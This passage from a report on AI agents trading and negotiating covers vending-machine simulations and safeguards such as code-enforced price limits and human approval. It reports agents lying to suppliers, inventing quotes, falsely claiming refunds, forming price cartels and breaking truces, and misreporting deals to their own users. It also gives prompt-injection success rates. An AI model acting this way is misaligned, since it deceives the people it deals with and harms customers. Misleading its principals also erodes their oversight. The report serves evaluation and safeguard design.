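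Instructions to bargain hard might have helped separate these causes. Some employees asked for this in their interviews, including one who told his agent to start with very low offers. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also asked for about $26 more. After Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the remaining effect was about $1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, which is also consistent with chance.

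This finding is limited evidence about the weaker model, because about three quarters of the agents across the four markets ran on Opus. The estimate mainly reflects the effect of telling a strong model to be tough. If Haiku lost money because it was too accommodating, the instruction might have helped it, and the average could have hidden the improvement.

The people who got the worse deals did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, though the sample is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus. These people saw the results of all four markets. A real customer would see only one result, and would have no reason to complain about getting $35 for a ruby after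 hoping for at least $30.

Haiku's users did a few dollars worse on each item than they would have with Opus, but they may still have traded at prices no worse than their own reservation prices.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Project Deal had no swindlers, but Vending-Bench 2 includes some. In this simulation from Andon Labs, which ran the office shop with Anthropic, an agent runs a vending machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices, pays daily fees and handles refund requests. According to Epoch AI, some suppliers are adversarial, and deliveries can arrive late or fail. A model's score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

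According to TechFeed, each agent starts with $500, and a single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. An agent can't keep all those messages in its context window, so the test also measures how well it keeps track of its business.

The record has roughly doubled since late 2025. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 in early 2026, beating the previous record of $5,478 held by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. That is about 18% of the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy would earn, though the estimate isn't based on people playing the game.

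These scores reflect more than resistance to exploitation, because an agent can raise its balance by avoiding fraudulent suppliers, keeping the machine full or cheating other people. Opus 4.6 cheated, according to Claude World. It told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. In fact it was buying from competitors too and placed only one more order there, but the claim won it a 40% price cut. It also cited made-up low quotes for chips and falsely told a customer that it had processed a refund.

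### A newer model that fell for more scams

A newer, more capable model from the same company can be easier to cheat than the one before it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and found it better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all of the company's tests of ability, but it did much worse on Vending-Bench 2. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership", more than Opus 4.6 had on average at the end of the year.

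Opus 4.8 also paid honest suppliers too much, about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did. If a can of soda sells for $2.00 and Opus 4.7 buys it for $0.80, Opus 4.8 would pay about $1.60 and make a profit of $0.40 on each can instead of $1.20.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model offers an explanation. Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in withstanding adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other bad behavior, so it left the training out for Opus 4.8. The new model behaved better in the simulation, but scammers fooled it more often and it negotiated worse.

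Opus 4.8 was also weaker against one kind of planted instruction, hidden text that tries to take over an agent operating a computer. When both models could reason first and had no extra protection, single attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.5% against Opus 4.7, though there were only 14 test cases. In a test with web browsers, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 40% against Opus 4.7, but the attackers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, which favored the newer model.

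Andon Labs suspects that memory also played a part. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. The extra text filled its context window more often, and each time the system compressed the history into a summary. This compression happened more than twice as often as at the next lower setting, where Opus 4.8 scored much better but still below Opus 4.7. The model also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes.

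The two explanations predict different mistakes. An agent that lost its notes about a fraudulent supplier would pay that supplier again, whereas an agent that never learned to be suspicious would also pay new suppliers. Separate figures for first and repeat payments would show which mistake cost more. The membership is also ambiguous, because a promise of lower prices would persuade a credulous agent, while a promise of guaranteed deliveries might persuade a cautious one.

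Eagerness to please fits only part of Opus 4.8's behavior. When it competed with other agents for sales, it charged well above their price for a Coke and refused to lower its own after sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning". Customers in that simulation nearly always buy the cheapest drink. Holding out against customers lost the model money, as did giving in to suppliers.

### Selling against other agents

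In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade goods and transfer money. They know the others are AI agents, but human names hide which model runs each machine. The instructions put them under pressure. In one round, agents that made too little money faced shutdown, according to instructions quoted on a reference page titled *Andon Labs*. Agents can report each other to the management, but in the July 2026 round every report received the same automatic reply and no action followed.

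Agents in this market can lose money by trusting a rival. In early 2026, a rival model posed as a teammate and got Claude to reveal strategy. Claude could not confirm the claim and knew that the rival would profit from it, so this is a fairly clear case of trusting too much.

Reece (2026) quotes an account of a subtler case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol suggested that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

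Customers look for the lowest price, so a one-cent difference matters a great deal. Suppose they buy 90 bottles a day. At the agreed price, each of the three agents would sell 30 and earn $19.50. If Sol charged one cent less and all the customers went to it, Sol would earn $57.60 and the other two would earn nothing until they noticed.

Sol's rivals could not check its promise in advance, and Sol had an obvious reason to break it. But they could see any change in its price immediately and cut their own in response, so trusting Sol put only a short period of sales at risk. In a market that runs for a year, it can be sensible to accept such an agreement and watch the other side closely. These agreements are price-fixing, which is illegal in most countries and hurts customers, so the people buying drinks benefit when one is broken, even though the rivals lose.

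TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces in that round, more than any other model, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. These totals would be more informative alongside the number of truces each model joined. Opus 5 also invented quotes from competing suppliers to get better prices. It recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing up the products.

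Despite this conduct, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Sol had paid customers $655 in refunds over six runs, while Opus 5 had paid $8.54. If both totals cover the same six runs, avoiding refunds saved Opus 5 only about $108 per run compared with Sol.

Press reports have sometimes confused the two versions of the test. Opus 5 earned the $11,182 while running a machine alone, but TechRepublic presents it as the result of a competitive year. The table lists results from the two versions separately for five Claude models.

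| Model | Running a machine alone | Competing with other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Recruited all three rivals into a price cartel |
| Opus 4.7 | Above Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Beat Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | Much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, later beat Fable 5 |
| Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting | Finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
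| Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000, second to GPT-5.6 Sol |

An agent's competitive score depends on which models it faces. Opus 4.8 lost to its opponents in May and beat Fable 5 in June. An agent can also earn less when competing because rivals take some of its customers, so a model that makes $11,000 alone and $7,000 against rivals has not necessarily become worse at business or easier to cheat.

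### Can an agent be hard to cheat without cheating?

Anthropic's account of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 suggests that models that are harder to exploit are also more willing to exploit others. The same training had made Opus 4.7 harder to scam and more dishonest, and both tendencies weakened without it. The small model that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained to make a profit also received lower honesty scores.

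A plausible reason for the link is that an agent rewarded for its final balance earns more by doubting a supplier's false claims and also by lying to the supplier. Training that rewards only the balance will strengthen both habits unless something penalizes the lying. Anthropic's training combined business skills with defenses against adversarial agents, so either part could have caused the dishonesty. The two models also differ in other ways, and Anthropic does not report results for a version of Opus 4.8 that kept only the defensive part.

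Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, went back to deceiving others but did not trade any better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model falsely told a supplier that it had a lower quote from a competing distributor. It also planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies so that it could control the rival's prices. In the five competitive runs, it was the only model that proposed fixing prices, but it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

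GPT-5.5 never accepted a price-fixing proposal in those runs. It finished ahead of Fable 5 and had beaten Opus 4.8 in an earlier round. An agent can therefore do well against rivals without joining their cartels. GPT-5.6 Sol is a less clear example, because it paid its refunds but also tricked its rivals over the price floor.

Andon Labs acknowledges that five runs is a small sample. In its other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was also more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

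Opus 4.8 shows that a model can be easy to cheat and also willing to harm customers. It lost far more money to swindlers than its predecessor, but it also agreed to fix prices and threatened a price war against an agent that charged less than the agreed amount. In one run it raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34% after reaching an agreement. When it did refuse to collude, it tended to mention the risk of punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned ethics.

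The agents often recognized that they were in a simulation. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. A model that cheats simulated customers for this reason might treat real ones better. It might also treat them worse, since ordinary honesty tests evidently did not predict how Opus 5 would act when its only goal was to make more money than its rivals. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models only days before these results came out.

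Resistance to exploitation also needs to be measured separately, because a final balance can't show whether GPT-5.5 did well by avoiding dishonest suppliers or by keeping its machine stocked and its prices low. Andon Labs measured resistance directly by comparing payments to fraudulent wholesalers, but it compared only two models from one company, and the one that lost more was the more capable model on most other tests.

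## Safeguards that have been tried, and what they changed

Only a model's maker can restore the kind of training that Opus 4.8 lacked, but a firm that uses a model can change what its agent sees, what the agent may do, and who must approve its decisions. Anthropic made several such changes in the second phase of its office shop.

### Cost data, advance payment and forced research

After the shop lost money on metal cubes in the first phase, Anthropic changed the inventory system to always show what each item had cost. The agent no longer had to look up or remember the figure, so the change addresses shallow search and lost context. It can't help when an agent knows the cost and gives the goods away anyway. The phase-two agent in the newsroom gave everything away, though it presumably had the same data.

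The agent could also create payment links, which let it collect money before it ordered anything. When a customer offers $100 for $15 worth of drinks, the agent can send a link and order only after the customer pays, so it doesn't have to guess whether the offer is a joke. Payment links are one of the few safeguards that protect a trusting agent from false promises and also remove a cautious agent's reason to turn the customer away.

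In the first phase, the agent responded to requests for new products by immediately quoting a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second phase, Anthropic prompted it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices rose and quoted delivery times grew longer. Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes, and it directly addresses shallow search. The shop may have lost some sales as a result, but selling ten items at $10 each when they cost $15 loses $50, while selling only four at $20 earns $20.

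An agent's research covers only the questions it thinks to ask. Before proposing its onion contract, the supervising agent looked up wholesale prices but not whether the contract was legal.

### A supervisor with the same blind spots

The supervising agent was meant to put pressure on the shop's agent. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price could have a margin below 50%, so each item had to sell for at least twice its cost. After Anthropic introduced it, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. The supervising agent also refused more than a hundred requests from the shop's agent to treat customers leniently.

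However, the supervisor approved about eight such requests for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A discount gives up part of the price, whereas a refund gives up all of it. For example, a shop that granted 20 discounts of $1 and 4 refunds of $5 a week would give up $40. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, it would give up $64. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of its supervisor.

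Some of this leniency may have been right, since a customer whose order never arrives should get the money back. Advance payment may also have raised the number of refunds, because customers can only reclaim money they have already paid. Someone would have to review a sample of the approved requests to estimate how many were mistakes.

Anthropic says the supervisor performed poorly partly because it ran on the same underlying model as the agent it supervised. If false stories fool each agent one time in ten, and their errors are independent, one attempt in a hundred gets past both. But when both run on the same model, a story that fools the shop's agent will probably fool the supervisor too, so the success rate may stay close to one in ten. In the newsroom, forged board papers fooled both. The supervisor also heard about customers mainly from an agent those customers had already persuaded.

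The two agents could also pull each other off task when no customer was involved. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had talked all night about "eternal transcendence". But the hundred or so refusals show that giving a model a different role changes its decisions to some extent. A supervisor running on another model might share fewer blind spots with the agent it oversees, and one that required evidence from outside the conversation would not need to judge the customer's story.

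An agent that designed and ordered custom merchandise helped the shop more than the supervisor did. Anthropic thinks this was partly because the shop's agent could then concentrate on food and drinks. Dividing the work this way gives each agent less to track but adds no check on either.

### Price limits in code

The supervisor's 50% rule was a message, which works only while the agent follows it. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* measured how often sellers broke their own cost limits. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B that answers without reasoning did so in 38.3% of negotiations, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did so in 35.9%. Training reduced the rate for another version of Qwen3-30B from 14.8% to zero in negotiations like those it had trained on, but this does not guarantee that the model will always keep to its limits in other settings.

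A program can guarantee that an agent keeps to a price limit. The agent proposes a price, the program compares it with a limit stored outside the agent's context window, and the offer goes out only if it passes. Neither a long conversation nor a forged document can change the limit, whatever the agent believes. Erdogan and colleagues' game software stopped Claude Sonnet 5's loss-making trades this way. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) describes a purchasing system that checks every action the model proposes before carrying it out. In the freight negotiations of *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), sellers must keep their offers within a fixed range and can never raise a price they have already lowered.

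A price limit prevents a loss, but it doesn't secure a fair share of the surplus. Suppose a bag of rice is worth $2.00 to a buyer, and sellers' lowest prices are equally likely to be anywhere between $1.00 and $2.00. If sellers can always talk the buyer's agent up to its limit, a limit of $2.00 lets it buy every time and gain nothing. A limit of $1.50 gives it 50 cents on each purchase, but half the sellers can't sell that low, so the average gain is 25 cents per seller, the most any limit can achieve in this example. The lower limit protects a credulous agent by making it refuse some good trades, just as a cautious agent would.

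The buyer can recover some of those trades by approaching several sellers. The planner in *Parallelism or Concession?* estimates how likely a seller is to accept each price, and uses the estimates to choose a price cap and a number of simultaneous negotiations. In the rice example, a buyer that wants a 75% chance of a deal could offer one seller up to $1.75 or two sellers up to $1.50. With three sellers and a limit of $1.50, the chance is 87.5% and the average gain rises to about 44 cents, before the cost of the extra conversations. The planner also accounts for the cost the buyer may face if two sellers accept at once and it is committed to both.

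A program can enforce a spending limit only if it knows the full price. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page lists a nightly rate that includes a mandatory charge, but it doesn't mention tax, so the agent can't tell whether the stay fits the budget even after reading the whole page. A strict program would refuse the booking even though the stay might fit the budget, and a lenient one might let the agent overspend.

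A price limit doesn't help when an agent walks away from a good offer, because the program that enforces the limit checks only the deals the agent proposes to make.

### Letting a program set every offer

A stricter design takes the whole decision about price away from the model. *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) tested models as buyers, bargaining for 930 Amazon products with a seller running on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The buyers had a budget of 80% of each item's list price. On their own, most made opening offers of 81% to 100% of the budget, and every model lost money overall because it often went over budget.

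Xia and colleagues then had a short program make the offers, while the model only wrote the message that went with each one. The program opens at half the budget, raises its offer in equal steps towards the full budget, and accepts as soon as the seller's price is no higher than its current offer. With a budget of $80 and ten steps, the buyer opens at $40, then offers $44, and can never pay more than $80.

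The paper reports that the share of negotiations ending in a deal rose from 26.67% to 88.88%. In its table of seven models, the average deal rate for sales that could benefit both sides rose less, from 35% to 83%. The program fixed two bargaining errors, opening too high and exceeding the budget.

Some of the gain came from a weak opponent. The program's first offer was 40% of the list price, but the seller's cost averaged about 51% of it, so a seller that wouldn't sell below cost would usually have refused. Buyers using the program took between 141% and 285% of the combined profit, which is possible only if the seller lost money overall. In the few cases where the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, so that no price could suit both, the buyers still closed 66% to 88% of the sales. A price floor in the seller's code would have prevented these sales.

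Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, tried the same schedule with six newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The seller ran on DeepSeek-V3.2. The schedule closed only 36.2% of single-item sales, while the same models closed 96.4% when they chose their own offers. They explain that a fixed schedule can't adapt, so patient sellers let the talks run on without a deal and impatient ones walk out.

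Each outcome's score was a weighted sum of the buyer's share of the surplus, the price cut it won, and how closely the item matched what it wanted. On single items, the schedule averaged 0.997 and the models on their own averaged 1.582. The schedule held out for better terms but failed to reach a deal in most negotiations. If failed negotiations count as zero, as seems likely from the figures, it scored about 2.8 per completed deal, compared with about 1.6 for the models.

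With two of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the schedule scored better than both the unaided model and the researchers' method, which asks the model to estimate the seller's cost. But it closed 77% of sales when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the messages and about 5% when OpenAI's two small open models did. The program followed the same schedule for all of them, so the difference must have come from errors in the format of the replies or from the wording of the messages, which a seller can evidently react to even when a program sets the price.

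Freight brokers, who hire carriers to move goods, need a more adaptive concession schedule. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) uses a formula that concedes early when the range of acceptable prices is narrow and late when it is wide. Halfway through the available rounds, the broker has moved about 79% of the way to its target when the range is narrow and about 18% when it is wide. The broker never offers more than a fixed maximum and never withdraws an earlier offer. Two of the three researchers work for a freight company, and all the loads in the study were synthetic.

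They compared the formula with an unconstrained broker running on a small open model from OpenAI, each negotiating with five types of scripted carrier. The formula closed 64.4% of deals and saved an average of 0.690 of the price range on each. The model closed 69.6%, a difference that could be due to chance, and saved 0.642. The average saving per load attempted was therefore almost the same, at 0.444 for the formula and 0.447 for the model. With carriers who barely moved from their opening price, the formula closed only 4.4% of deals and the model closed 32.9%. A broker with a customer waiting might therefore prefer the model, while one that can leave a load for later might prefer the formula.

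| Study and setting | Deals when the model sets the price | Deals when a program does |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, seven older models, GPT-3.5 seller | 35% | 83% |
| Oh and colleagues, six newer models, one item | 96.4% | 36.2% |
| Oh and colleagues, six newer models, several items | 92.0% | 57.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, freight, scripted carriers | 69.6% | 64.4% |

Nguyen and colleagues add that their formula doesn't take the carriers' messages as input, so planted instructions can't change its offers. None of their experiments included such an attack. A message could still be written to corrupt the step that extracts the carrier's price from it. Even then, the ceiling would limit the damage to overpaying within the range.

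### A safeguard that looked effective

A test can also overstate what a safeguard does. Zhu and Chang (2026) describe how this happened to them in *When Guardrails Look Effective*. They simulated hotel bookings in which a buyer's agent and a seller's agent exchanged questions for two rounds before the seller made an offer. The hotel could add extras such as breakfast or a view. Both agents ran on the same model, which was one of three small sizes of Qwen2.5.

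The marketplace had two rules. One blocked questions and answers about the buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives, which a seller could use to set a higher price. The other stopped the seller from including optional extras in the basic package, so that buyers could decline them. Zhu and Chang measured total welfare, which is the booking's value to the buyer minus its cost to the hotel and what the buyer could have gained elsewhere. The price doesn't affect this total because it only moves money between the buyer and the hotel.

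The first test showed a clear benefit from the rules at every size, but most of it disappeared when both arms used the same offer format and the same choice rule. In the first test, sellers in the arm with the rules could list a basic room and separate extras, and software picked the best combination for the buyer. Sellers in the other arm had to put everything into one take-it-or-leave-it package, so even a generous seller could not offer breakfast as an option.

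| Model size (billions of parameters) | Gain from the rules, first test | Gain with the same format in both arms | 95% interval for the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

The gain at the largest size was also unstable. The researchers ran three more trials, with and without the rules, for each of the four buyers who had gained most there, by 229 on average. The average gain fell to 37.6, and one buyer's gain became a loss of 68.3. Some drop was expected because the researchers had picked the most extreme results. The test also had too few cases to detect an effect smaller than about 181.

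Zhu and Chang derive four checks that a simulated market should pass before anyone draws conclusions about a safeguard from it.

The first is that the agents respond to their incentives. If they do, a seller should earn more when pushed harder to make money. In a small trial with the largest model, a seller under extra pressure to profit asked more probing questions but earned 33.8 on average, compared with 57.5 under the standard instruction. With only three buyers, the trial doesn't prove that the seller ignores incentives, but the study hasn't shown that the seller it tested was seeking profit.

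The second check is whether the two arms differ only in the safeguard. The first hotel test failed this check. The third is whether the effect is larger than the variation between repeated runs, with several runs for one buyer counted as one case. The fourth is whether the study reports completed deals, each side's gains and the total, so that readers don't mistake a transfer from one side to the other for an overall gain.

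Tests with scripted sellers show why the fourth check matters. When a program played a seller that simply maximized its profit, the rules raised buyers' gains by 44.0 and cut the seller's by 68.5, so the total fell by 24.5. When the program forced unwanted extras on buyers, the rules raised buyers' gains by the same 44.0 but cut the seller's by only 25.3, so the total rose by 18.7. A marketplace operator should care about this difference, although a buyer choosing a safeguard for its own agent would gain the same amount in both cases.

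Zhu and Chang don't conclude that the rules fail, because their models were small and most of the simulated buyers had such poor alternatives that almost any booking would have been attractive.

### The same checks on the other safeguards

The table applies the four checks to the safeguards with published measurements.

| Safeguard | Did the other side pursue its own gain? | Did only the safeguard change? | Did the study repeat its runs? | Does it report both sides' gains? |
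|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's phase-two changes | Yes, until staff lost interest | No, the model, tools and instructions changed too | No, there was one history and no control | No, only the shop's |
| Program sets offers (Xia and colleagues) | Doubtful, since the seller sold at a loss | No, the program also removed format errors | One run for each product, but across hundreds of products | Yes, through the two sides' shares |
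| Freight formula (Nguyen and colleagues) | Yes, by design, because a script played the carriers | Nearly, though the model also had orders to favor closing deals | Yes, ten runs per case for the model | No, only the broker's |

The 2024 study had a format problem much like the one in the hotel test. Phi-2, a small model not trained as a chat assistant, produced a valid negotiation for 47 of the 930 products on its own and for 890 with the program. Some of its improvement came from no longer having to write offers in the required format. Current models rarely make such errors, so this matters less for them.

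Scripts also help with the first two checks when they control the opponent. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a fixed program decides every supplier's prices and concessions, and a language model turns each decision into chat, so any two agents that behave identically get identical terms. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) similarly fixes the counterpart's price in advance and tells the model writing the message to repeat it exactly and add nothing new. The drawback is that a scripted supplier can use only the tricks written into its program.

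### Suspicion, checking and human approval

Evaluations of any safeguard that blocks deals should report both the share of frauds it stops and the share of genuine offers it refuses. Suppose an agent receives 100 offers, of which 5 are frauds that would cost $40 each and 95 are genuine and worth $4 each. A filter that stops 80% of the frauds and refuses 10% of the genuine offers saves $160 and gives up $38. If only one offer in 100 is a fraud, the same filter saves $32 and gives up $39.60. The filter saves more than it gives up when more than about 1.2% of offers are fraudulent.

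Li and Shi's suspicion prompt helped one model but made GPT-5-mini refuse even more, so the result depends heavily on the agent. They also relied on single runs, which do not meet the third check. Anthropic says firmer prompts helped curb its shop agent's unwise discounts, but it does not report by how much, or how many reasonable requests, if any, the agent then refused.

An agent that checks claims before acting on them should lose fewer good trades than one that is suspicious of everything, because true claims pass the check. The closest practical example is the forced price research in the office shop, though it checked the agent's own quotes, not customers' claims. A check also needs a source that the speaker doesn't control. An agent that compared the forged minutes with other documents from the same customer would have learned nothing.

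When a person must approve a deal, they often see only what the agent reports. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. In half of the negotiations, the agent could consult a simulated user, who had to consent to the final deal. Users saw their agent's private messages to them but not its conversation with the other side.

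When an agent had a user to consult, its side's payout rose by 13.7% on average. These agents held their positions longer and made about five offers instead of three. The gain was largest in simple sales with one price, and close to zero in games about dividing several goods. Users who gave real guidance only at the start produced about half the gain. The gain vanished when users answered every question with a variant of "I'll leave it to you", so the benefit came from what users told their agents.

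The agents misreported the negotiation to their own users in about 13% of runs. In one run, the agent urged its user to accept, claiming the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model. Misreporting had practically no relationship with the payout, so it was not an effective tactic. Agents with a user also told the other side that a flexible preference was a fixed condition in 17% of runs, compared with 3% for agents without a user.

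These results weaken the case for relying on the agent's own summary. A program could copy the price and terms from the actual offer onto the approval screen, so that the user consents to the offer itself. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, one large assistant scaled back its in-chat checkout in March 2026 and sent purchases to the merchant's own checkout, where shoppers can see the price. Payment protocols for agents now also record what the user authorized, which helps settle disputes but can't prevent a bad deal that falls within the authorization.

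Pan and colleagues did not include fraudsters or count the good deals that users turned down, so their study doesn't give either of the two figures. Their users were also language models, which read every message. A person who has to approve dozens of purchases a day may stop reading the messages, and would then resemble the user who left everything to the agent.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

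Showing the agent its costs, collecting payment before ordering, and enforcing the principal's true reservation price in code do little harm whatever the cause of the losses, because they leave almost every profitable trade open. The other safeguards change how the agent treats offers it might have handled well, so they can lose money if the cause is misdiagnosed.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Harm if the diagnosis is wrong |
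|---|---|---|
| Credulity | Check claims against a source the speaker doesn't control, and ask for payment or proof first | An overcautious agent gets another reason to refuse good trades, and a compliant one still gives in to requests that contain no claim |
| Caution | Give the agent evidence about typical prices and sellers, and let it take good odds up to a fixed loss | A credulous agent accepts more bad offers |
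| Compliance | Fix prices and discounts in code, and send exceptions to a person or a different model | An agent that was conceding for good reasons loses sales it would have won |
| Poor bargaining skill | Let a program set the offers | An agent that already bargains well closes far fewer deals, as the newer models did |
| Shallow search | Require price research or several quotes before any commitment | A credulous agent hears more sellers' claims, and every purchase takes longer |
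| Lost context | Keep costs and rules in view, and store the most important limits outside the context window | An agent that knows the rules and gives in anyway carries on as before, while its principal thinks the problem is solved |
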